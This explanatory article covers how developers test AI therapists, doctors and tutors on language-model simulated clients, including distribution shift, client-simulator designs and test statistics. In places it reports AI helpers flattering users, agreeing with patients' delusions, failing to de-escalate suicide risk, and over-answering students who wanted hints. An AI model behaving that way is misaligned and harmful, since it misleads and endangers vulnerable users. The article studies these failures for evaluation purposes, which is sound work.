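# Testing AI therapists, doctors and tutors on simulated clients before deployment

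## What is an AI that imitates practitioners, and why might it fail new clients?

Some conversational AI systems, which we call helpers, now do some of the work of therapists, doctors, counsellors and tutors. A person types or speaks, and the helper answers roughly as a practitioner would. Nearly all helpers run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

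Developers often test an AI therapist, doctor or tutor on simulated clients before releasing it. These clients are also language models, each playing a person who needs help, such as someone with panic attacks, a patient with chest pain or a student stuck on fractions. Developers do this because the AI learns much of its professional manner from records of experts at work, and the people who use it after release may not resemble the people in those records.

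### Copying the therapist, or aiming at the result

Practitioner imitation means training an AI helper to respond as human practitioners did in recorded sessions. Suppose a developer has a large store of therapy transcripts. In one session, a client whose partner has left her says she is thinking of calling him again tonight, and the therapist asks what she hopes to hear. The developer feeds the helper the conversation up to the therapist's turn, has it assign probabilities to the possible next words, and adjusts it to make the therapist's actual words more probable. After millions of such adjustments, the helper responds to most situations in the transcripts with something close to what a therapist would have said.

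The general method is imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the whole problem as predicting the expert's next action. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) distinguish imitation learning from reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, because the learner sees what the expert did but gets no reward signal.

Outcome optimization uses the same client but scores the helper differently. The developer lets the helper try various replies and looks at what happens to the client afterwards, such as how she rates her mood at the end of the session or whether she follows through on a plan. Replies that tend to come before good results become more likely. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, but a developer who builds ten versions of a helper and keeps the one whose clients report the best mood is also optimizing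 outcomes.

Imitation may be safer because training a helper to raise that mood rating can reward flattery. The rating will go up if the client gains some perspective on the breakup. It will also go up, perhaps faster, if the helper tells her that she did nothing wrong and that her ex never deserved her, or if she comes to rely on the helper for comfort every evening. Training uses only the rating, so if flattery raises it more reliably than a hard question does, training strengthens flattery, even if nobody at the company intends it. Imitation rewards a flattering reply only if therapists in the transcripts flattered their clients at similar moments. Because imitation doesn't reward the helper for changing the client, it gives the helper no reward for manipulating her.

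Imitation is an example of myopic training, which scores each reply without regard to what happens in later turns. The helper's question at turn five is compared with the therapist's words at turn five, whatever the client does at turn six. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar property as a defect. It criticizes reinforcement learning on stored conversations, where the system answers from a fixed history that it did not help to produce, because such training ignores how the system's replies influence what comes later. For someone worried about manipulation, this property is an advantage, because a system that gets no credit for steering a conversation has no training pressure to get better at it.

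An AI that faithfully imitates therapists will still try to change its clients, because therapists do. If some of the therapists in the records encouraged dependence, the AI will have learned to do some of that too. Imitation does remove one danger, that a search process could discover ways of influencing people that no therapist in the records used. How much this helps depends on how good the therapists were.

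### Clients the records do not contain

A helper trained by imitation has an expert's example to follow only for situations that an expert handled in its training data. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those that arise in use. A therapy helper can face two distinct kinds of distribution shift.

One reason the helper may fail is population shift, which means that its new clients differ from those in the transcripts it learned from. For example, the transcripts might come from adults in weekly outpatient therapy, and the helper might then meet a sixteen-year-old or a man who hears voices. It answers as fluently as before, without any warning that the client is unfamiliar. It extrapolates its reply from clients whose transcripts looked similar, and that reply may be fine or badly wrong.

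A client can be unfamiliar without belonging to any recognized group. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reviewed conversations from a mental-health app and found a user with a private code for self-harm, which no collection of past transcripts could have included. Shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts or scars, and colours for urgency, with black for thinking about it intensely and red for being about to act. When the user later wrote only in code, the app's safety classifier, a separate program for detecting signs of suicide risk, did not trigger.

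Developers usually build a helper from a general language model already trained on a large part of the internet, including medical textbooks and many first-person accounts of illness. The helper can therefore draw on some information about the kinds of clients missing from its transcripts. But it has no examples of an expert handling such clients, and general text is an imperfect substitute because it contains bad advice as well as good.

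The other kind of distribution shift, which we will call self-induced shift, can happen without new clients, because each reply the helper gives becomes part of the conversation it must continue. If the helper makes an odd remark at turn three, the client responds to it, and by turn four the helper is in a conversation that no therapist in the records would have had.

### How small departures add up

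The problem is older than chatbots. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrated it with a racing game. A program learned to copy a person's steering from the images on screen, but its kart kept falling off the track, which floats in space. More laps by the same driver did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a second experiment, a program learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* from an expert planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no examples of what to do from that position.

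Ross and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, show that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts for itself. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the worst-case number of mistakes.

Therapy transcripts are better to learn from than kart laps in one respect because they show therapists recovering from mistakes, such as misjudging something and offending a client. But a language model is more likely to make different mistakes, such as repeating itself or referring to a sister the client never mentioned, and the transcripts will contain few examples of recovering from those.

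Wang and colleagues carry the analysis over to dialogue. They had reinforcement learning in mind, but their Theorem 3.1 holds for any two ways of choosing replies, so one can read it with an imitating helper on one side and the therapist it copies on the other:

$$\left|J_{\text{helper}}-J_{\text{therapist}}\right| \le R_{\max}\,\bigl[\,H\varepsilon_0+(H-1)\varepsilon_1+\dots+2\varepsilon_{H-2}+\varepsilon_{H-1}\,\bigr]$$

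J is the total score that the helper or the therapist can expect over a conversation of H turns, under any scoring rule the evaluator chooses. The helper never has to see the score. R_max is the largest score a single turn can earn. The important quantity is ε_i, the average gap at turn i (counting from zero) between the helper's probabilities for the next reply and the therapist's. It is measured on conversations that the therapist conducted. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible replies, so a value of 0.01 means that 0.5% of the probability is on different replies.

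The proof goes turn by turn. The AI and the practitioner start with the same clients, so their conversations do not differ at first. At each turn i, the AI's choice of reply adds at most ε_i to the difference. The client's answer cannot add to it, because the same kind of client answers both. The difference in histories at any turn is therefore no more than the sum of the departures so far, and the possible loss of score at that turn is proportional to that difference. Adding up these losses over the conversation gives the departure at turn i a weight of H − i, the number of turns from that point to the end, so an early departure can lower the total score more than a late one of the same size.

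Suppose ε is 0.01 at every turn. For a conversation of 5 turns, the sum is 0.01 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 0.15. The maximum score is 5 times R_max, so the possible loss is 3% of the maximum. It rises to 10.5% for 20 turns (2.1 out of 20) and 25.5% for 50 turns, even though the helper is equally accurate per turn in each case. If the helper's departures had no effect on later turns, the loss would stay at 1% at any length. A developer who checks a helper against transcripts held back from training measures only ε, and could easily overestimate how well the helper will do over a full session.

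These figures are upper bounds, because many clients will ignore a strange remark and carry on. In Wang and colleagues' example of the bad case, a maths tutor makes a small logical error early on, and the student objects or gets confused. The tutor has learned only from error-free explanations, so its attempts to respond make matters worse.

The theorem does not cover population shift, because its proof needs the same clients at the start and the same client behaviour throughout. One could restate it for a new population by comparing the helper with a therapist who treats those people, and the algebra would still work. But ε would then be the gap between the helper and that therapist in conversations with the new clients, and the developer has no such conversations to measure it on. For example, the developer could not infer the value of ε among teenagers from an ε of 0.01 among adults in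 outpatient care.

Theorists have since disputed how bad self-induced shift has to be. Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic growth in the older analysis came partly from how it measured the learner's errors. The shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss (the standard way to train language models), uses one set of parameters for all time steps, and copies an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Therapists don't meet that last condition, because two good therapists will say different things to the same client, and one therapist will say different things on different days. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable, which roughly means that an expert who took over after a bad move could still get most of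 the value back. In therapy, recoverability surely varies from one mistake to another.

Direct evidence that language models have trouble with their own earlier turns comes from general-purpose models, not from helpers trained to copy practitioners. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, collected real exchanges between patients and verified physicians on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. They put the patients' questions, one after another, to five models from 2024 and 2025. One of the five, GPT-4o, also scored every answer, including its own, against the physician's. In 238 conversations, the rate of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third question. A wrong answer made a later wrong answer between 1.9 and 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model. That ratio alone does not prove that one mistake causes the next, since some patients have harder problems and follow-up questions may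 be harder than opening ones.

A cleaner way to test for cause is to change the conversation history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real multi-turn chats with AI assistants and had four models answer with either the full conversation or a shortened version. Replacing each earlier AI reply with a one-sentence summary often left the new answers as good as before, and sometimes improved them. In one chat, a user asked for code using one method of analysis and later asked to switch to another. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from its old reply that did not belong in the new code, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Their chats covered subjects such as coding, science and creative writing, so the size of the effect in therapy is unknown, but the mechanism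 is the one the theorem describes. The problem persists in newer models. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (October 2026), a paper on finding and repairing the turn at which a conversation failed, still lists over-reliance on past wrong turns among the likely causes of failure.

### Ash, a helper already in use

The user who wrote in code was using Ash, an app made by the New York company Slingshot AI and released to the public in July 2025. Ash is a useful example because it began with imitation and, according to its makers, later went beyond it.

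*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study by company staff and university researchers that now includes data up to September 2026, describes how Ash was built. The company further trained a general language model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymized transcripts related to mental health, covering several schools of therapy, including cognitive behavioural therapy, psychodynamic therapy and motivational interviewing. Tech Brew (2025) put the therapy data at about 1% of the size of the base model's own training data. Ash can therefore draw on a great deal of general text when a client is unlike those in the transcripts, which could help or harm the client.

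Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* lists three phases: training on the behavioural-health data, adjustment by the company's clinical team, and then reinforcement learning on "signals from the conversation", both immediate and longer-term. The later phases matter more for the distinction between imitation and outcome optimization. In the founders' launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, one of them wrote more specifically that they train Ash with reinforcement learning "based on what actually helps our users". According to the post, Ash picks up on users opening up, having insights and following through on their goals, as opposed to what merely feels good in the moment.

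Taken at face value, that is outcome optimization on top of imitation. The choice of signals shows that the founders had thought about flattery, and following through on a goal is harder to fake than a good mood. But it is still an effect on the user, and rewarding a system for it could reinforce pushing users toward it. Hull and colleagues describe the later stages more cautiously, as fine-tuning on therapy conversations followed by alignment based on clinicians' annotations and human feedback on the model's outputs. The two descriptions can both be true. However, a clinician who marks a reply as poor judges the reply itself, while a signal that the user opened up measures the reply's effect, so how far Ash has moved from imitation depends on how much weight each carried.

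Ash also shows how evidence can leave out a population. Hull and colleagues followed 299 adults in the United States, 82% of them women, all with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. They excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe substance use or active suicidal thoughts, and they say their results do not extend to those groups. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI likewise presents Ash as a wellbeing app for everyday struggles, not for crises. People in distress still use it. Clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). Ash gave crisis resources in all six, which is reassuring, though six cases are limited evidence.

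### Why developers want a rehearsal

Ross and colleagues fixed the kart's driving with a method they named DAgger. They let the program drive, mistakes included, and had the expert supply the right steering for the positions it got itself into. Then they added those answers to the training data and repeated the process. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. The method works because the program's own errors reveal where it needs instruction.

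A therapy helper could learn the same way, with clinicians writing the reply that should have followed each of its blunders. But it would have to make those blunders first, and a real client who hears something cruel or stupid at a bad moment can't be reset like a kart that falls off the track. Old transcripts can't take the place of real clients, because they show how clients answered the therapist, not how they would answer the helper. Some populations may have no transcripts at all. Stamatis and colleagues argue that developers should also audit real conversations after release, but they accept that simulated tests are useful early on, when no such conversations exist.

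So developers look for a test client that can respond to the helper but can't be harmed by its mistakes. A language model can play this role if given a written description of a client. It is cheap to run, can hold as many conversations as needed, and can play a teenager in one and a widower in the next. But it also makes errors, which in the worst case compound over a conversation as the helper's do.

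Medical schools came to a similar solution decades before language models existed. In the early 1960s Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, wanted a fairer way to judge how students examined patients. Real patients differed from one another, tired of repeated examinations, and had symptoms that could change between examinations. Barrows coached a healthy woman to simulate a patient with paraplegia and multiple sclerosis, including the findings a student would get when testing her reflexes and sensation. Each student met the same case, and the woman responded to what that student did and could report afterwards how the student had treated her. Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson described the method in 1964, calling it the programmed patient. Many doctors disliked bringing actors into medicine, but standardized patients, as they are now known, became a routine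 part of medical training and examinations.

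## How is a simulated client built and a test run?

The woman whom Barrows coached memorized a case, followed instructions on how to behave, and improvised answers to questions she hadn't been prepared for. A language model can improvise too, but without a detailed case and firm instructions it tends to play an unrealistic client, one who explains her problems clearly and accepts advice gladly. In *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024), experienced clinicians talked to a GPT-4 client that had been given only a general description of depression or anxiety, and one of them said it felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

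Suppose a developer has trained an AI therapist on sessions with adult outpatients and wants to know how well it will work with teenagers. One simulated client is a sixteen-year-old who stopped going to school after panic attacks on the bus and has started drinking in the mornings.

### From a case record to a character

Building a simulated client from a real person's record leaves the model less to invent. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) used de-identified psychiatric records, each with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. A language model turned each record into a person's story, adding personality traits and a social background. A separate call to a language model checked the story against the record and listed its facts, marking each as taken from the record, added to fit the diagnosis, or made up to fill out the character. The team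 gave flagged stories one revision and dropped any that still had serious errors, leaving 212 usable profiles from 320 cases.

The persona describes the client's character, background and manner. The next step is to write rules for what the client will say and when. In Mohammadi and colleagues' profiles, every fact has a disclosure level. The sixteen-year-old might volunteer the panic attacks, mention a falling-out with a friend if friends come up, admit to missing school if asked directly, and hide the drinking at first.

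These levels are only instructions, and the model playing the client has the whole profile in its prompt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, found it hard to control what such a client reveals, so they add the profile to the prompt gradually. Their simulated clients are based on 83 profiles of real smokers who had talked to a counselling chatbot. At the start, the prompt contains only the smoker's background. A separate program stores the smoker's reasons for quitting, obstacles and possible next steps. It adds at most one of these items to the prompt per turn, and only if the counsellor has asked about that kind of item. If the counsellor asks about three kinds at once, the program adds nothing.

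A client also needs an inner state that changes with the conversation, or a kind helper and a rude one will get the same answers. Zhu and colleagues give their simulated smoker a running score based on the last ten turns. It goes up when the smoker speaks in favour of quitting and down when the smoker argues for carrying on. The smoker will discuss next steps only once the score reaches 3, and will end the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for a commitment before then.

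This builds a theory of counselling, motivational interviewing, into the client. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change before making any plans. A helper that follows this approach will do well with these clients because the designers programmed them to respond to it. The test relies on the unchecked assumption that real smokers respond the same way.

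Finally, the helper should see no more than a practitioner would. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests covering medicine, maths tutoring and four other fields, divides the information by role. The helper gets the conversation and any tools it may use. The model playing the client also gets the persona and the facts this person would know, and only the graders get the reference answers. If the record doesn't mention allergies, the client doesn't know of any, but may not claim to have none. Mohammadi and colleagues hide the diagnosis even from the model playing the patient, so that the model can't reveal it, though they concede that details added to fit the diagnosis may still give it away.

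Information can also leak from the simulator to the helper. One of the three counsellors that Zhu and colleagues tested received the simulator's own signals about the client's state. Its results give an idea of how much perfect information would help, but no counsellor in a clinic receives such signals.

### Profiles and rules written by experts

The easiest way to get a model to play a client is to put the client's full description in its prompt, so the client's quality depends on who writes it. For *Patient-Ψ*, two clinical psychologists wrote 106 cognitive models, which are diagrams used in cognitive behavioural therapy to connect a person's beliefs with their distress. They took ideas from summaries of therapy transcripts but made up new cases.

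Each model has eight linked parts. Relevant history, core beliefs, the rules derived from those beliefs, and coping strategies form the background. The other four describe an episode: a situation, the automatic thoughts it sets off, and the resulting emotions and behaviour. The sixteen-year-old might have the core belief that she is helpless, follow the rule that she must avoid any place she can't leave, and automatically think "I'm going to pass out" when the bus doors close. With this structure, GPT-4 can answer unscripted questions, such as how she feels about lifts, in a way that is consistent with the rest of the model.

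The psychologists also wrote instructions for six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, wandering off the subject, and eager to please, so one cognitive model can produce several different clients. But 94 of the 106 models include a core belief of helplessness and only 15 include one of worthlessness, so a developer who drew clients at random would test mostly on clients who believe they are helpless.

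Clinicians often know how a difficult client behaves but not how to make a language model behave that way. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) lets them correct the simulated client as they talk to it. A counsellor can praise, criticize or rewrite a reply, and a language model turns this feedback into a general rule that the client follows from then on, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation.

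When Louie and colleagues examined 276 replies from the simulated client, 55 of them (20%) broke a rule or did not suit the conversation. GPT-4 had trouble following rules with several parts, and it sometimes responded hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had offered. The researchers therefore added a check before each reply is sent. A model splits the rules into yes/no questions, decides which ones apply, answers those, and rewrites the reply if any answer is no.

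Twenty-five counsellors then used the tool and produced 123 rules, many of which told the client to say less or to speak more casually. They had also made clients from a written description alone, and found that words like "reluctant" and "not talkative" had little effect. Louie and colleagues had learned from a pilot to ask each counsellor to recreate a hard case from memory, because "realistic" meant too many things. This method suits the developer who has no transcripts of teenagers but can ask someone who has treated them, though the simulated client will then be based on one counsellor's memory of a teenager.

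### An explicit model of feeling and trust

Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) object in *PatientAct* that a client with a fixed style resists whether the therapist is warm or dismissive. They also object that earlier profiles record what a client believes but not how she came to believe it. Their own profiles use a standard clinical scheme, the 5Ps: the presenting problem, what precipitated it, what predisposed the person to it, what perpetuates it, and what protects them. For the sixteen-year-old, the perpetuating factor might be that staying at home brings relief, which makes the next bus ride harder.

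The client's everyday facts stay in the prompt. A language model breaks the rest into separate memories and gives each one a threshold on a scale of trust from 1.0 to 4.0. The client's trust starts at 2.5. Suppose the memory of her drinking has a threshold of 3.5 and the helper asks about alcohol in its third message. The program finds that the question is about a memory she isn't ready to share, so it withholds the memory but records that the subject is uncomfortable. The model then picks one of seven emotional reactions, such as scared, and an intensity for it. Next it picks one of eight behaviours, in this case resistance, and one of seven forms of resistance, such as giving minimal answers, changing the subject or getting defensive. It writes her reply only after making these choices.

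After the exchange, the model judges how the helper's behaviour affected her trust and raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5. After four slightly helpful turns, her trust would reach 3.5, and she would answer a question about alcohol truthfully. The scale comes from a study of 212 real counselling sessions, which found that trust usually rose in small steps and fell less often but further. The numbers are less exact than they look, because a language model decided how much trust each memory requires and the designers chose the step sizes.

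Sabour and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it. When they put the whole profile back into the prompt, human raters' scores for the quality of the client's resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78 out of 5. This supports Zhu and colleagues' decision to keep secrets out of the prompt.

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) record the inner state in more detail. Their simulated patients have alcohol use disorder, and each is scored from 1 to 5 on ten psychological measures, including hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober. After each message from the helper, the model interprets it in light of the patient's beliefs, updates the scores, states why they changed, chooses a way of managing the emotion, and then replies. In their example, the patient believes he is beyond help and takes a suggestion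 of complete abstinence as an impossible demand. His hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, but he says only that it's easier said than done.

The log lets a developer find the message that preceded a rise in hopelessness, even when the patient's words showed little sign of it. Because the log is a language model's account of how such a patient would feel, it is weak evidence of harm on its own, but it is useful for choosing which passages a clinician should read.

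### Training on what people actually wrote

The third method changes the model itself. Companies train chatbots to be thorough and clear, whereas people asking for help are often vague and leave things out. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used most of a set of 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model, UserLM, to predict the person's messages instead of the assistant's.

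To make UserLM steerable, the researchers had GPT-4o write a short summary of what each person wanted, and trained the model to continue from that. Without a summary, a developer couldn't direct the simulated user towards a task, and with a fully detailed one, the model just repeated it. UserLM also learned to produce an end marker where the real person had stopped writing, so it can end a conversation, which chatbots prompted to play users seldom do. It matched real users' wording more closely when training started from a base model rather than one already trained to be an assistant.

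This is behaviour cloning again, applied to the user's side of the conversation, and it has the same weakness. UserLM learned from people who use ChatGPT for many purposes, and its training data doesn't show how a frightened teenager talks to a therapist.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each learner. One learner's records are too few to train a model from scratch (the median learner in their collection of English essays wrote three), so they first trained a shared model on many learners. For chess, they trained the shared model on 100,000 records from 100 players, then adapted it to each of 30 other players using 1,000 of that player's records. They did the same for 15 learners of English, with 73 records each, and 15 maths students, with 153 each.

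The chess simulators picked the real player's move 51% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted with the player's history. In maths the gap was much smaller, 64% to 61%. Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator corrects a mistake after a tutor's hint, which the chess simulators did 91% of the time. However, they counted reaching the correct move as success, whatever the real player would have done. A language model wrote the chess and maths hints, so no real student had responded to them. A simulator that understood every hint immediately would get a perfect score on this measure, but a tutor tested on such simulators would look better than it is.

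Fine-tuning also requires words from the people the model is meant to imitate, and the developer's problem is that some of these people are missing from the records. Sometimes their words can be found elsewhere. Teenagers, for example, write in forums, even if no therapist replies. When no such text exists, the only source left is an expert's description, and the developer has to prompt the model with that instead.

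### Running the test

The test starts with a list of how the people likely to use the helper differ from the people in its training data. Age and diagnosis are obvious items. Manner also matters, because clients who volunteer little may be rare in transcripts that a clinic chose to share. Steenstra and colleagues based their 15 personas on published subtypes of alcohol use disorder. A test built this way covers only the differences that somebody thought of. For example, no such list would have included the private colour code that one Ash user had for self-harm.

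Next the developer samples clients. Sabour and colleagues draw age, occupation and other traits in realistic proportions, and a program looks for implausible combinations, such as a child who drinks. Some filter is necessary, but a strict one could remove the sixteen-year-old this test is for. Realistic proportions also yield too few clients from rare groups. If one user in fifty hears voices, a sample of 300 will contain about six such clients. It is better to set the number of clients in each group and reweight the results if an overall figure is needed.

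Then the conversations run, with a program passing messages back and forth. In Steenstra and colleagues' version, each patient goes through several sessions, and the measurements follow a cycle:

- Before a session, the patient fills in questionnaires about symptoms.
- During it, the program tracks the ten measures and watches for crises. If one occurs, it checks whether the helper asks about the danger, tries to reduce it, directs the patient to emergency services and, where possible, alerts a human.
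- Afterwards, the patient rates the relationship with the helper, and the program scores the transcript for good technique.
- Between sessions, a language model writes the patient's diary for the following week and decides whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse, dropping out or a suicide attempt.

The last step extends the test to harms that appear only after a conversation has ended. But a language model invents the relapses, so counting them shows which helpers the model predicts will do harm. Those predictions may be sound, or they may reflect a bias about what good therapy sounds like.

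Scoring thousands of transcripts by hand is too expensive, so developers mostly use judge models, language models that grade a conversation against written criteria. They are better at some questions than others. In *Patient-Ψ*, GPT-4 read transcripts and identified five items from the client's profile, such as the situation and coping strategy, with 84% to 97% accuracy. But it rated the plain GPT-4 client as the most realistic, although clinicians had liked that client less. On all five criteria, Sabour and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.4, preferred a version of their client without the reaction and resistance steps, while human raters marked that version lower.

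Those judges were grading clients, but there is little reason to expect them to grade helpers any better. A judge model can probably detect reliably whether the helper asked about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians, or teachers if the helper is a tutor, should judge matters such as whether it asked at a good moment. They should score at least a sample of the conversations without knowing which system produced each one.

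It also helps to use different models for different jobs. In *PersonaChatBench*, GPT-6 Luna does most of the work of simulating users, grading, and checking whether the simulated users kept to their parts. It is also one of the 20 helpers being tested. If it portrays a worried patient unrealistically, it will probably also treat that portrayal as realistic when grading and checking.

### The same case in different voices

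If a helper does worse with teenagers than with adults, the cause may be how teenagers talk or that their problems are harder. A paired test separates the two by presenting the same case through different personas. Deng and colleagues took 200 medical cases and gave each one five personas plus a neutral patient. The clinical facts, the patient's opening message and the helper's first reply were the same in all six versions. After that the conversations diverged, and graders counted how many of the questions a doctor should cover had been dealt with.

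All 20 helpers covered more with a well-informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried one who knew little medicine, by an average of 7.1 points out of 100 (95% interval 6.4 to 7.8). The illness was the same, so the difference must come from how the patient talked and how the helper responded. Results need to be reported by group because an average over all patients would have hidden this difference.

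These two personas differ in several traits at once, so comparing them can't show which trait is responsible. Deng and colleagues also included pairs that differ only in how far the patient trusts the doctor at first, and their scores differed by only about 0.2 points. Distrust may have made little difference because the simulated patients rarely showed it. In a separate check, the distrustful, hurried patient displayed its assigned traits only about 18% of the time when it had an opening to do so, compared with 81% for the forthcoming patient.

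### What 300 conversations without a failure can prove

Suppose the developer runs 300 conversations with simulated teenagers and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. A helper with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

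Now suppose that the 300 conversations come from ten personas, with 30 conversations each. Conversations with the same persona tend to turn out alike, because whatever in that client trips the helper up, or fails to, is there every time. Statisticians describe the likeness with a correlation, ρ. At 0, one conversation with a persona reveals nothing about how the next will go. At 1, all 30 end the same way and the developer really has ten observations. In between, a standard approximation for n conversations, with m per persona, gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative:

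$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{300}{1+29\times 0.2}\approx 44$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 conversations are worth about 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%. Running more conversations with the same ten personas barely helps, as the same calculation shows for other designs:

| Personas | Conversations with each | Total | Effective number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
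| 10 | 30 | 300 | 44 | about 7% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | about 6% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 107 | about 3% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 | about 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | about 1% |

With ten personas, the effective number can never exceed 50, however long the computer runs, so the developer should spend the budget on new clients. A run without failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the value of 0.2 has to come from another source, such as an earlier version of the helper that sometimes failed.

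Published tests vary in how they handle this. Steenstra and colleagues ran 369 sessions, but only about 60 with each of six AI systems, and all used the same 15 personas. Deng and colleagues calculate the interval for their paired comparison by resampling whole cases, which accounts for the similarity between conversations about the same illness but not for the choice of personas. If they had written five different personas, the gap could have fallen outside the interval.

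Both bounds also assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half, the bounds roughly double. They also apply only to the clients that this simulator would produce if it kept making them in the same way. If real sixteen-year-olds hide their drinking in ways that the simulated ones never do, the helper could miss it most of the time with real clients and still show no failures in 300 simulated conversations.

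## What have these tests found about helpers facing unfamiliar clients?

Helpers have done badly in most of the published tests that used difficult simulated clients, but the tests seldom show why. The transcripts a helper learned to imitate may have lacked an example to follow, the underlying language model may have a weakness that no set of transcripts would fix, or the scoring may be wrong. A developer needs to know the cause, because collecting more transcripts helps only with the first problem.

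### General chatbots as therapists, doctors and tutors

Some of the most alarming failures involve systems that nobody trained to copy therapists. Steenstra and colleagues tested six AI systems on simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. In the 369 sessions, systems sometimes agreed with a patient's delusions, which the researchers call "AI psychosis", and sometimes failed to de-escalate a risk of suicide. Imitating therapists probably doesn't explain such failures in general chatbots. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is a more likely explanation, at least for the cases involving delusions.

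Harm in therapy is difficult to score because a patient who confronts a painful memory may feel worse temporarily as part of getting better. A rise in a simulated patient's hopelessness could therefore follow from good therapy. Steenstra and colleagues note that estimates of how often human therapy causes adverse events range from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definition. This makes a count of simulated harms hard to compare with the rate in human therapy. Agreement with a delusion is easier to judge because a clinician can see it in the transcript.

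The medical test in *PersonaChatBench* also used general models, 20 in all, with 1,200 conversations planned for each. Their coverage scores were 7 points higher with forthcoming patients than with private, hurried ones, partly because a model can get credit for a topic it never asked about if the patient volunteers the information. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55 with a private patient and 90 with a well-informed one, who told it about examination findings, blood tests and an MRI scan that the private patient never mentioned.

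The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was much wider for some helpers than for others. GPT-6 Sol scored 11.6 points lower with the private patient, while MiniMax M3, which had the highest score overall, lost only about 2. The helpers could send up to 20 replies, but conversations with the private patient contained about four on average. A hurried patient could also end the conversation, so the helper was not always responsible for how short it was. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs patients expressed, but only 41 for covering the medical history. It seems to have given patients what they asked for without finding out what they hadn't mentioned.

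Deng and colleagues found a different weakness when they tested the same 20 models as maths tutors. They gave each of 205 problems, from school competitions to olympiad proofs, to six student personas and a neutral student, for 1,435 planned conversations per model. All the students working on a problem started with the same knowledge and the same difficulty. One grade measured whether the tutor's final solution was correct, and another whether the tutor helped in the way the student had asked.

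Average correctness differed by at most 1.6 points between kinds of student, but how well the tutors gave the kind of help students wanted varied more. All 20 models did this less well for students who wanted a hint, so that they could attempt the next step themselves (75.3 out of 100), than for students who wanted a worked example (86.6). In one conversation, GPT-6 Luna set up the whole calculation for a student who had asked for a hint, leaving only the final evaluation to do. The cause is probably a general chatbot's habit of giving complete answers. It is not weak mathematics, because the gap was just as large on problems where all six students' conversations ended in a correct answer. The correctness grade would not have revealed the problem, because it is based on the tutor's solution and not on what the student learned.

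Some of the larger differences between students may be noise. On the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 86% with one persona (25 of 29 problems) and 69% with another (20 of 29). But these scores come from one conversation per problem, and Deng and colleagues picked out this pair because the difference was large.

### Specialised counsellors and clients who resist

In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that helpers trained on counselling sessions were less prepared for a difficult client than general chatbots. They tested 19 counsellors: four general models, including GPT-5.4; 11 models that other teams had specialised for counselling; and four versions of their own system, two of which were trained by reinforcement learning with simulated clients.

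Simulated clients often stop resisting after a few sympathetic replies, which can make almost any counsellor look effective. Qin and colleagues therefore built clients whose resistance depends on what the counsellor does. Each client has beliefs that counselling might trigger, such as "if I try something difficult, I will fail". After each counsellor message, the model playing the client identifies the topic and checks whether it relates to one of these beliefs. If so, the model checks whether the counsellor has just confirmed the belief, for example by setting homework that sounds impossible. The client becomes defensive or evasive if the belief was confirmed, and otherwise mostly cooperates.

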